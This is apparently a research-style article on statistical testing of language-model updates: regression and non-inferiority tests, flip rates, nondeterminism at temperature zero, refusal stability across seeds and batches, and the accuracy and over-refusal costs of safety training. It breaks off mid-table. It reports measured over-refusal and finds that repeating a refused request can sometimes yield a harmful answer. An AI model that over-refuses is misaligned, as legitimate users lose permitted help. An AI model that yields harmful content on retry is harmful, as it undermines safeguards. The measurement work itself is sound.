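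*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) contrasts non-inferiority with a rule that releases an update unless the data show significant harm. In the paper's example, an update lowers a score by 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The "no detected harm" rule releases this update 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time. Noisier data make the "no detected harm" rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder, so the former gives developers an incentive to test less.

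The conclusion then depends on the margin. Drug regulators can base it on earlier trials against a placebo. According to *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*, the US Food and Drug Administration typically asks in its guidance that a new drug preserve at least half of the established drug's proven benefit. A chatbot update usually has no such trials, so the margin has to come from a judgement about consequences. A margin in percentage points can also be more permissive than it appears. A one-point margin allows only a modest increase in a failure rate of 6.5%, but it allows a rate of 0.5% to triple. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* found that when success rates in medical trials were high, margins that seemed moderate in percentage points often allowed the odds of success to halve.

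Small losses also add up. If each test uses enough prompts, ten updates that each raise the failure rate by half a percentage point could all pass a 1-point margin and leave the system 5 points worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference version or setting a limit on the total loss.

A new version can pass and still introduce failures, as it does 15 times in the example. If one of them is a refusal to explain what to do after an overdose, 25 corrected answers about vitamins don't make up for it. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose giving each class of severe failure its own limit, which gains elsewhere can't offset. Each limit needs its own test set, because 1,000 mixed questions may include only a handful about overdoses.

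### Negative flips

A newly broken prompt is called a negative flip. The term comes from research on image classifiers, where developers found that a more accurate model could still fail on pictures the older model had labelled correctly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues argued in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) that reducing negative flips can matter as much in practice as reducing overall error. They trained the new model to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to examples the old one got right. Later researchers applied the idea to language processing, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extended it to updates that make a model newly vulnerable to manipulated inputs.

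Software developers use regression tests to check that an update hasn't broken existing functions. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) argued that these tests need fundamental changes for LLM services, which providers often update silently, because one prompt may have many acceptable answers, small changes in wording can alter the model's behaviour, and the same input can produce different outputs.

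*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. In one such flip, Qwen2.5, an open model, gave the expected answer, blue whale, to a question about the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In the paired table, the negative flip rate is 15 out of 935, or 1.6%. Dividing by all 1,000 prompts gives 1.5%. The two figures are close here, but they differ greatly when the old version fails often, so a report should state the denominator.

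Sheng and Lu also found that these flips didn't occur only on the questions where the old model had been least confident. Retesting only the prompts that seemed difficult before an update would therefore miss some regressions.

### The same-version baseline

Some of the 15 apparent regressions may be due to chance. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 prompts fail half the time on both versions and the rest always give the same result. Each unstable prompt has a $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ chance of passing on the old version and failing on the new one, and the same chance of doing the reverse. A tester should then expect 12.5 apparent regressions and 12.5 apparent fixes even if the versions behave identically. The 15 observed regressions are close to that number, but the 25 observed fixes are far more than chance would usually produce.

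The baseline therefore answers a question that McNemar's test doesn't. The test asks whether the flips favour one direction, and the baseline shows whether there are more flips than an unchanged system would produce. Let a prompt's failure probability be $p$ on the old version and $q$ on the new one. The chance of a flip between versions is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p) = \underbrace{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}_{\text{average same-version flip rate}} + (p-q)^2.$$

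Subtracting the average of the two versions' own flip rates from the flip rate between them leaves the squared change in failure probability. The example has 40 flips between versions and 25 expected within each version, an excess of 15. This could come from 15 prompts that reversed completely or from 60 whose failure probability moved by 50 percentage points. If all the changes were complete reversals, the most likely split would be 12 or 13 real fixes and 2 or 3 real regressions.

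To estimate the baseline, testers run each version at least twice on the whole set. Kaplan did this as a "null test" for 40 model configurations. On one set of questions, two samples from the same configuration typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. The unmodified model's score also varied by up to 3 points between servers, so a baseline measured on one server may be too low for a later comparison that uses another. Running the two versions side by side, in alternating order, reduces this risk.

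A model's total can stay nearly the same between runs even when its baseline rate of changed verdicts is high. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) retested an unchanged Claude Opus 5 on 18 flawed problems that it should have rejected. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but seven of its verdicts changed, four away from rejection and three towards it. A developer who had installed an update between the two runs could easily have mistaken those changes for effects of the update.

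The baseline gives the expected number of false regressions, but testers have to rerun the 15 suspect prompts to find out which ones are false. They should judge each prompt only on the new runs, because they selected it for passing on the old version and failing on the new one. In 20 fresh runs per version, a prompt that passes half the time will fail about ten times on each version, while a broken one will almost never fail on the old version and almost always fail on the new one. In a case Jarmak describes, one programming task gave a configuration a lead of 0.300 on a scale from 0 to 1. After three reruns of each configuration, the difference on that task was exactly zero.

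In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran a whole benchmark of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times on Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. In comparison, single runs at temperature zero flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over the repeated runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did reliably change.

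These figures probably overstate the number of real changes. Cacioli used a method from psychotherapy research that assumes the same average noise for every question, so a difference of two successes in ten counted as reliable. Questions with success rates near 50% are much noisier than average. If the success rate stays at 50%, two sets of ten runs will still differ by at least two successes about half the time. An exact test on each question would be stricter. A prompt that never failed in ten runs of the old version would have to fail at least five times in ten on the new one to reach $p<0.05$.

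### Why repeated runs of one prompt are not independent

Counting repeated runs of a prompt as separate pieces of evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose the tester runs all 1,000 prompts five times on each version, and each version gives the same outcome on a prompt every time. Pooling the runs produces 75 newly broken pairs and 125 newly fixed ones, and McNemar's $p$ drops from 0.15 to below 0.001. The extra runs show that the outcomes are repeatable, but the evidence about how the update affects other medical questions still comes from only 40 flipped prompts.

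The remedy is to treat each prompt as a cluster, a group of results that belong together. The simplest method is to average the five runs on each version, take the difference $d_i$ for each prompt, and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 differences:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

In the example, this gives the same 0.63 points as before. But a clinic that cares only about these 1,000 questions can be nearly certain which ones changed, because every outcome was perfectly repeatable.

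Different prompts can also form clusters. A test set may contain six paraphrases of one dosing question or ten questions about one patient record, and an update that breaks one often breaks the others. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage. Kaplan handles paraphrases with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on thousands of random resamples. Each resample draws whole questions with all their paraphrases. None of this requires new mathematics; *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models with pairing and clustering, describes every method it contains as decades old.

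### Many subgroups

An average can improve while results get worse for one group of users, so testers often repeat the comparison for each medical specialty, language or type of request. Each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent subgroups and no real change, the chance that at least one test gives $p<0.05$ is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the tester then reports only a "significant" result for cardiology, readers can't tell that it was the most extreme of 20.

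The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 subgroups each $p$ must be at most 0.0025. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest $p$ with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* applied Holm's correction across all 40 of its main comparisons. Repeated testing over time also raises the chance of a false positive.

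Corrections for multiple comparisons help avoid false alarms, but in a release rule they can let harmful updates through. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update after which performance in one subgroup declined by 2.2 points, just over the allowed 2.0. With 512 examples per subgroup, a rule based on a corrected test for significant harm released the update 92.7% of the time with one subgroup and 99.7% with 32. The rate rose because each added subgroup made the threshold for detecting harm stricter.

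A rule that requires non-inferiority in every subgroup released the same update less than 3% of the time, without any correction for the number of subgroups. None is needed because a harmful update is released only if the harmed subgroup passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Safe updates often fail too, because every subgroup needs enough prompts to demonstrate non-inferiority. If none of a subgroup's 50 prompts flips, the rule of three still allows for about 6% of similar prompts being newly broken, so the test can't rule out a 1-point worsening. When Zhang and colleagues tried the rule on small image classifiers with 35 to 37 examples per class, it rejected every proposed update.

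Testing many candidate updates raises the chance that an unacceptable one passes. For example, a developer might try 100 settings for a safety classifier and release any that passes. In another of the simulations, all 100 candidates were slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, yet at least one passed an uncorrected test 97.5% of the time. Dividing the significance threshold by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. A developer can also avoid the problem by choosing one setting on separate data and testing only that one.

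### Youden's J

The medical questions in the example are all legitimate, so the test can't detect under-refusal. A system that answered every request would get a perfect score. Testers therefore need a second set of prompts that the policy says to decline, and some combine the two results into a single score called Youden's J:

$$J = \text{share of harmful requests refused} - \text{share of legitimate requests refused}.$$

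Youden's index equals 1 minus the under-refusal rate minus the over-refusal rate. A perfect system scores 1, a system that refuses harmful and legitimate requests equally often scores 0, and one that refuses legitimate requests more often scores below 0. The index comes from medicine, where *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (Youden, 1950) proposed it as a way to decide whether two imperfect tests for a disease really differ. *RefusalBench* (2026) applies it to biological research prompts, with dual-use requests in place of harmful ones.

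J is a better measure than the raw refusal rate because a system can't raise J by refusing everything. J still hides trade-offs, as three invented versions show.

| | Harmful refused | Legitimate refused | J | Separation $d'$ | Threshold $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Version B | 97% | 17% | 0.80 | 2.84 | −0.46 |
| Version C | 95% | 19% | 0.76 | 2.52 | −0.38 |

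Versions A and B have the same J, but B refuses 7 percentage points more legitimate requests. The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which models a refusal as the result of comparing how harmful a request seems with a threshold. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses these measures to separate a system's ability to distinguish the two kinds of request from its general readiness to refuse. If $H$ and $F$ are the shares of harmful and legitimate requests refused, and $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, then

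$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

A lower $c$ means more refusals. An update from A to C would reduce J almost entirely by lowering the threshold, with little change in $d'$. A developer may be able to reverse this by adjusting a filter, but the fall in J alone might suggest that the system had become worse at recognising harm. Separating $d'$ from $c$ in this way assumes that perceived harmfulness follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of request, which may not be true of a system with several separate filters.

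J also gives equal weight to the two error rates. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* notes that J is a suitable summary when the two kinds of error are similarly serious. For a chatbot, they are likely to differ in both seriousness and the number of people affected. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 requests a 1-point rise in over-refusal blocks 999 more legitimate requests, while a 1-point rise in under-refusal lets one more harmful request through. J falls by 0.01 in both cases. Testers should report both rates alongside J, because whether the one harmful request matters more than the 999 legitimate ones depends on its content, which could be anything from a rude joke to a pathogen.

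Comparing J between versions requires a paired table for each set of prompts. The two sets contain different prompts, so the variances of their changes add. If the standard error for 1,000 harmful requests were 0.63 points, the same as for the medical questions, the change in J would have a standard error of 0.89 points and a 95% interval of about ±1.8 points.

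## Experiments: repeated runs of an unchanged system

Published baselines for unchanged systems range from fewer than 1% of safety decisions changing between runs to nearly a quarter of prompts receiving different decisions. Random sampling causes part of the variation between runs, and testers can turn it off by setting the temperature to zero, where the service allows it. Outputs still vary at temperature zero because the arithmetic behind the token scores doesn't always give the same result.

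### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

At temperature zero, an LLM picks the token with the highest score at every step, so two runs can differ only if the scores do. Each score comes from a very large number of additions, and the computer rounds as it goes. BF16, a 16-bit number format in common use for LLMs, keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change the total, using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0078, the closest value to 1.0043 that BF16 can store. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1.

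This doesn't yet explain why the order of addition would vary between runs. A popular theory is that GPUs, the chips that run most LLMs, do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects this theory. On a GPU, the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row, and generating text doesn't normally involve any operation whose order depends on which calculation finishes first. The order depends instead on how many requests the server handles together:

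1. To use its hardware efficiently, a server groups requests into a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
2. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can do all the additions for one request. In a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts.
3. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding and slightly alters the scores.
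4. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, this can reverse their order, and the model picks a different token.
5. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers may diverge completely from that point.

Nothing leaks from one user's request into another's answer. A server given exactly the same set of requests again would produce exactly the same outputs, but no user controls what the others send.

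Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would differ somewhere at least 92% of the time. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

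The company then replaced the GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical. The test covered only one prompt on one model, but the result is hard to explain unless batch size was causing the variation.

### From different rounding to different answers

The first divergence in the Feynman answers was harmless, because Queens is part of New York City, but other divergences change the result. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 hardware setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One was a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the setups. With FP32, a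 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits, its accuracy was the same on all 12.

The figure of 9.2 points comes from a competition set of only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.0 point. The two models that weren't built for reasoning varied by less than 2 points even on the competition problems. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token is another chance for two nearly equal probabilities to switch order. At one point where two runs diverged, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other.

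In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how close such ties are. They ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. For TinyLlama, a very small model, 59 of 100 answers to mathematics questions differed between the formats. At the point where the two answers diverged, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 cases were exact ties. In the answers that matched, the median gap was 5.9.

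The effect on results depends on the task. For Qwen2.5-3B, a somewhat larger model, changing the format altered whether the answer was correct on 19% of mathematics questions. On programming problems, only 26% of its answers were identical token for token, but about 98% had the same outcome when Du and colleagues ran the code. Counting changes in text would greatly overstate the instability of the programs.

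A refusal usually begins within the first few tokens, so rounding should have fewer chances to change it than to change the solution to a long problem. But a borderline request may produce a near-tie at the start.

### Refusals with different seeds and temperatures

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures. The table shows the share of requests whose responses flipped among the five seeds.

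| Temperature | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 12.6% |

Even at a low temperature of 0.3, sampling made the flip rates 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as at zero.

The seed has no effect at temperature zero, so the 5% to 12% of prompts that flipped at that setting did so for other reasons. Larsen compared the texts of the five responses for two of the models. Llama gave identical text all five times for 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. Most of Qwen's changes in wording did not change the decision, since its label changed on only 9% of prompts. Some of those label changes came from the judge, another LLM, which sometimes labeled identical texts differently.

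For Llama, one run at temperature 0 matched the majority label of the five runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the single run is one of the five that determine the majority.

Instability also means that a user who keeps repeating a refused request may eventually get a harmful answer. In 13% of the combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 responses fully complied with the harmful request. For these combinations, Larsen calculates that a user would typically need two attempts to get a harmful answer. But they include any combinations in which the model complied every time, so the figure doesn't show how many attempts it would take with a model that usually refuses.

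Broadwater used fewer prompts and repeated them more often. The accelerated prompt stress test ran 90 prompts from 18 risk categories up to 100 times each on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. With three runs per prompt at temperature zero, the models had average safety scores between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. With 100 runs, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts. Some increase is expected, because a rare failure has more chances to appear in 100 runs than in three, but the result does show that the shorter test misses some failures.

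Temperature barely affected the failure rate for three of Broadwater's four models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Larsen, because the two measure different things. Larsen counts the prompts whose outcomes vary, and Broadwater averages the failure rate over all the runs. Raising the temperature could make individual outcomes much less predictable without changing that average.

The failure rate of the fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, fell as the temperature rose, from about 8% at zero to 3% at 0.8. Broadwater's broadest definition of failure includes gibberish, which made up 6.1% of the model's responses at temperature zero. The improvement may therefore reflect more coherent answers rather than safer ones.

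### Refusals in different batches

Neither experiment isolates the effect of batch size. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, deliberately varied batch size by running the same prompts at temperature zero, both individually and in batches of up to 32. The study also included ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control, to show whether batching affected refusals in particular or outputs in general.

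In the first study, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, an automatic scorer recorded changes in 0.51% of safety labels, compared with 0.14% of labels on the control questions. This suggested that refusals were unusually fragile. A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, which could occur when a model merely reworded a refusal. The correction reduced the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%, but it depends on one reviewer's judgement.

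A larger study of 15 models didn't confirm that refusals were especially fragile. Safety labels and control labels changed about equally often, and the safety flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse 159 to 81. Nobody reviewed these flips by hand, so scoring mistakes may have inflated the rates here too.

Models whose text changed more under batching also had more safety flips, with a correlation of 0.91. Comparing texts is therefore an easy first check for testers, because a computer can do it without a judge. Kadadekar found no relationship between safety flips and the type of safety training a model had received, although 15 models are too few to rule one out.

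To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases that the scorer had marked as possible flips. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped again and 25 texts changed. With batch-invariant kernels on the same hardware, no labels flipped and no texts changed. This comparison links the flips to the order in which numbers are added, at least for three small models on one type of GPU. Kadadekar chose these cases because they had changed before, so 22 out of 55 isn't an estimate of how often prompts flip in general.

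Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in a batch matter and found no overall effect. However, the test could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 percentage points or more, and server records confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases. Of the 31 flips, 28 were in the unsafe direction, an imbalance too large to dismiss, though 31 flips are too few to support a firm conclusion.

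### Why the rates differ so much

At temperature zero, Larsen's flip rates are 30 to 75 times Kadadekar's corrected rate. The models and software differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how each experiment counts flips.

Larsen counts a prompt as flipped if any of its five responses has a different label from the others, while Kadadekar calculates rates over individual comparisons between batch conditions. For a prompt with two possible labels, five runs are 1.9 to 2.5 times as likely to include a difference as two runs are. Adjusting for this alone would lower Larsen's rates at temperature zero to roughly 2% to 6%.

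Larsen also uses three labels, so a change from a full refusal to a partial answer counts as a flip. When Larsen merged the partial answers with the refusals, the average flip rate across all temperatures fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Merging them with the compliant answers gave 17.8%. Neither merged rate is correct in general, because how much a partial answer matters depends on what it reveals.

The judges also make different kinds of mistakes. Kadadekar's first scorer could mistake a reworded refusal for a flip, which is why the review removed so many flips. Larsen's LLM judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1, gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts whose five responses were identical. If it were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would produce about 50 flips by itself, compared with the 81 that Larsen observed for that model. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels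 to only 1 of 643 such prompts, so judge error explains very little of that model's flip rate.

The choice of prompts may matter most. Of the 112 copyright-related requests in Larsen's collection, such as those for passages from protected works, 89% were unstable by the Safety Stability Index, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The baseline will be high if most requests are borderline and low if most are blatant, however steady the model is. A hospital or a bank therefore can't use the baseline from either experiment and has to measure its own, with the prompts, judge and number of runs it intends to use.

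### Frontier models and agents

Most of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. In November 2026, Mikaelson and colleagues published stability results for four frontier models, which chose between a sure payment and a gamble for 20 game tokens. The test doesn't involve refusals, but it measures how much a current model's decisions vary when nothing changes. The researchers repeated the choice 50 times at each sure amount and estimated the payment that a model values as much as the gamble. They reported the standard deviation of that estimate, so a larger number means less stability.

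At temperature 1, the standard deviation was 0.002 game tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. By the paper's own figures, Claude was the least stable of the four, although the text calls it "substantially more stable" than the others. Claude's valuation also changed by about 1.5 game tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate conversations, while the other three models' valuations didn't change.

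The three steady models show that a temperature of 1 doesn't by itself make decisions unstable. If a model gives one option a probability close to 100%, random sampling will almost always pick that option. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models have become steadier because they calculate the gamble's average payoff, which is 10 game tokens, and a calculation gives the same answer every time. Among 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, variation fell with nearly every generation, and the models' choices moved closer to those implied by that calculation.

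Refusals may not benefit in the same way. In more realistic scenarios, the researchers found that decisions were steady when the prompt stated a serious consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, and less steady when the model had to decide which consideration mattered most. A borderline question about a virus or a drug dose seems closer to the second case. The near-zero figures for the gamble are therefore weak evidence about how consistently the same models refuse.

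Agents have more opportunities to vary because every action affects what they see next. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Their twelve metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the ability to predict failure, and safety. The overall reliability score averages the first three, and the researchers report safety separately so that averaging doesn't hide rare but serious violations.

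Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks involving web browsing and file handling. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. They tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Most handled simulated tool failures well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

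Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also score higher because they fail more consistently, since a task that fails all five times gets a perfect consistency score. The researchers say this is probably why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks. A capable model's low consistency score may therefore come partly from tasks that it solves sometimes and a weaker model never solves.

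The evidence for slow progress comes from two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software. The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On GAIA, web content can also change between runs, so some of the variation may come from outside the model. However, the agents ran at temperature zero, so the results may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to do well.

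### What deterministic serving does and does not fix

Developers who run their own models can now remove the variation caused by batching. SGLang, a free program for serving LLMs, has offered a deterministic mode since 2025. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs in a test of 50 trials, and the deterministic mode always produced one. Even the two faster versions of the deterministic mode increased processing time by 34% on average, and LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Customers of a commercial service have to rely on the provider to make the change.

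Deterministic serving, where available, lets a developer reproduce a reported failure exactly. If a system wrongly refused to answer a user's dosing question, the developer can send the same request to the same version and see the same refusal.

The guarantee of identical outputs covers only one combination of model, software and hardware. Du and colleagues used standard settings that made repeated runs identical within each number format, yet outputs still differed between BF16 and FP16 on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. A provider that serves one model in both formats could therefore give two users different answers to the same prompt, even if each server's outputs are repeatable. Du and colleagues tried recalculating the final scores in FP32 whenever the top two were nearly tied. This raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points on one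 type of GPU, but the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more.

Determinism also doesn't remove the near-ties. It only makes each one resolve the same way every time. A request that a model comes close to refusing will look as stable as one it would never refuse, until someone adds a comma or rewords the request.

Deterministic serving can mislead anyone comparing versions. A version compared with itself shows no flips, so the same-version baseline is zero, but an update still shifts all the scores slightly and may flip any near-tie. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are so finely balanced that each version is equally likely to produce either outcome. About 25 of them will change with the update, even if it has no systematic effect on what the model refuses. Those 25 changes affect anyone who sends exactly those prompts, but they don't predict what will happen to similar ones.

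Testers can keep tests repeatable and still identify borderline prompts by using a fixed list of seeds at the product's temperature. SGLang's deterministic mode supports this because it accepts a seed for each request and gives the same output for the same seed, even above temperature zero. If testers run every prompt with the same 20 seeds, anyone with the same setup can repeat the test exactly, and a prompt refused with 11 of the 20 seeds is clearly borderline.

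## Comparisons before and after an alignment change

An update to a commercial model usually changes the training data, the post-training and the filters together. Experiments that change only one part of the alignment layer give cleaner evidence. Most of these experiments use open models, because anyone can retrain an open model and compare it with the original.

### The cost of safety training in reasoning

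In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples, each pairing a harmful question with a safe response. They changed nothing else. One copy was trained on the DirectRefusal dataset, where every question is followed by a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal. Another was trained on SafeChain, where each response comes after long reasoning about the request.

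The researchers then tested each copy on 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME24), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 further mathematics problems (MATH-500). They also asked 1,000 harmful questions and counted the harmful answers.

| s1.1-32B | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
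| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "safety tax". With DirectRefusal, the model's correct answers on MATH-500 fell from 458 to 244, which is far too large a drop to be chance. The loss with SafeChain is less certain. Nearly half of the 7-point fall in the average comes from AIME24, where the model got three fewer problems right. On GPQA it got 14 fewer right, which is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples. A paired comparison would be more sensitive, but the published totals don't show which questions changed.

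Two other reasoning models of the same size, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, each lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. After training on SafeChain instead, DeepSeek32B lost only one point, but it still gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the harmful questions, down from 50.7%. LIMO32B lost 8 points and gave harmful answers slightly more often (30.5%, up from 29.5%).

SafeChain's responses came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek32B lost so little because the examples resembled its own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the first model. They had the model rewrite the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words. If a rewrite was longer than 5,000 tokens, or commented on the instructions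 instead of following them, they kept the original text. Then they trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones.

| Safety examples | Reasoning accuracy, original wording | Reasoning accuracy, model's own wording | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
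| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% accuracy on reasoning and responded safely to 38.3% of the harmful prompts. R1-ACT gives the clearest comparison in the table because both copies were equally safe on these prompts, yet the copy trained on its own wording scored 21 points higher on reasoning. With DirectRefusal, part of the recovered accuracy may reflect weaker safety training, because the share of safe responses to disguised harmful requests fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

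In further tests, accuracy fell as Xie and colleagues added more of the original examples and recovered as they replaced a larger share of them with rewrites. They also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. Much of the damage to reasoning therefore seems to come from training a model on text unlike its own, and developers may be able to avoid doing that.

The size of the loss is harder to determine. The tests allowed 5,000 tokens for the working and the answer together, so a model that ran out of space could lose marks on questions it could solve. This may have affected even the starting model, which scored 28.7% on a general knowledge test where an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4%.

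A tester who counts only refusals would miss these losses. For example, after such an update, a medical chatbot could still answer every dosing question it answered before but get more of them wrong.

### The cost in false refusals

Neither experiment tested harmless requests that merely look dangerous, so their results can't show whether the safer models also refused more legitimate work. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measured reasoning, safety and false refusals together. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and the training reinforces those that score well. Another LLM scored each response to a harmful prompt on whether the model

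- assessed the danger in its reasoning;
- kept harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer;
- reached an answer consistent with its reasoning;
- offered safe and useful advice.

To protect the model's other abilities, Sun and colleagues trained it on mathematics, programming and general questions at the same time. They also adjusted the training steps. At each step, the safety examples push the model's weights in one direction, $g_s$, and the reasoning examples push them in another, $g_r$. If the two directions conflict, so that $g_s \cdot g_r$ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety update:

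$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

The adjusted update is then at right angles to the reasoning update, so a small enough step won't reduce performance on the reasoning examples. Larger steps can still reduce it, and the guarantee doesn't cover abilities missing from the examples.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy across five tests barely changed, from 65.5% to 64.8%, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Small gains on three other tests offset less than half of that drop, which would matter to a developer whose customers write software.

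False refusals changed much more. The next table shows their average over three sets of harmless prompts and the share of harmful prompts each version handled safely.

| 7B model | False refusals | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
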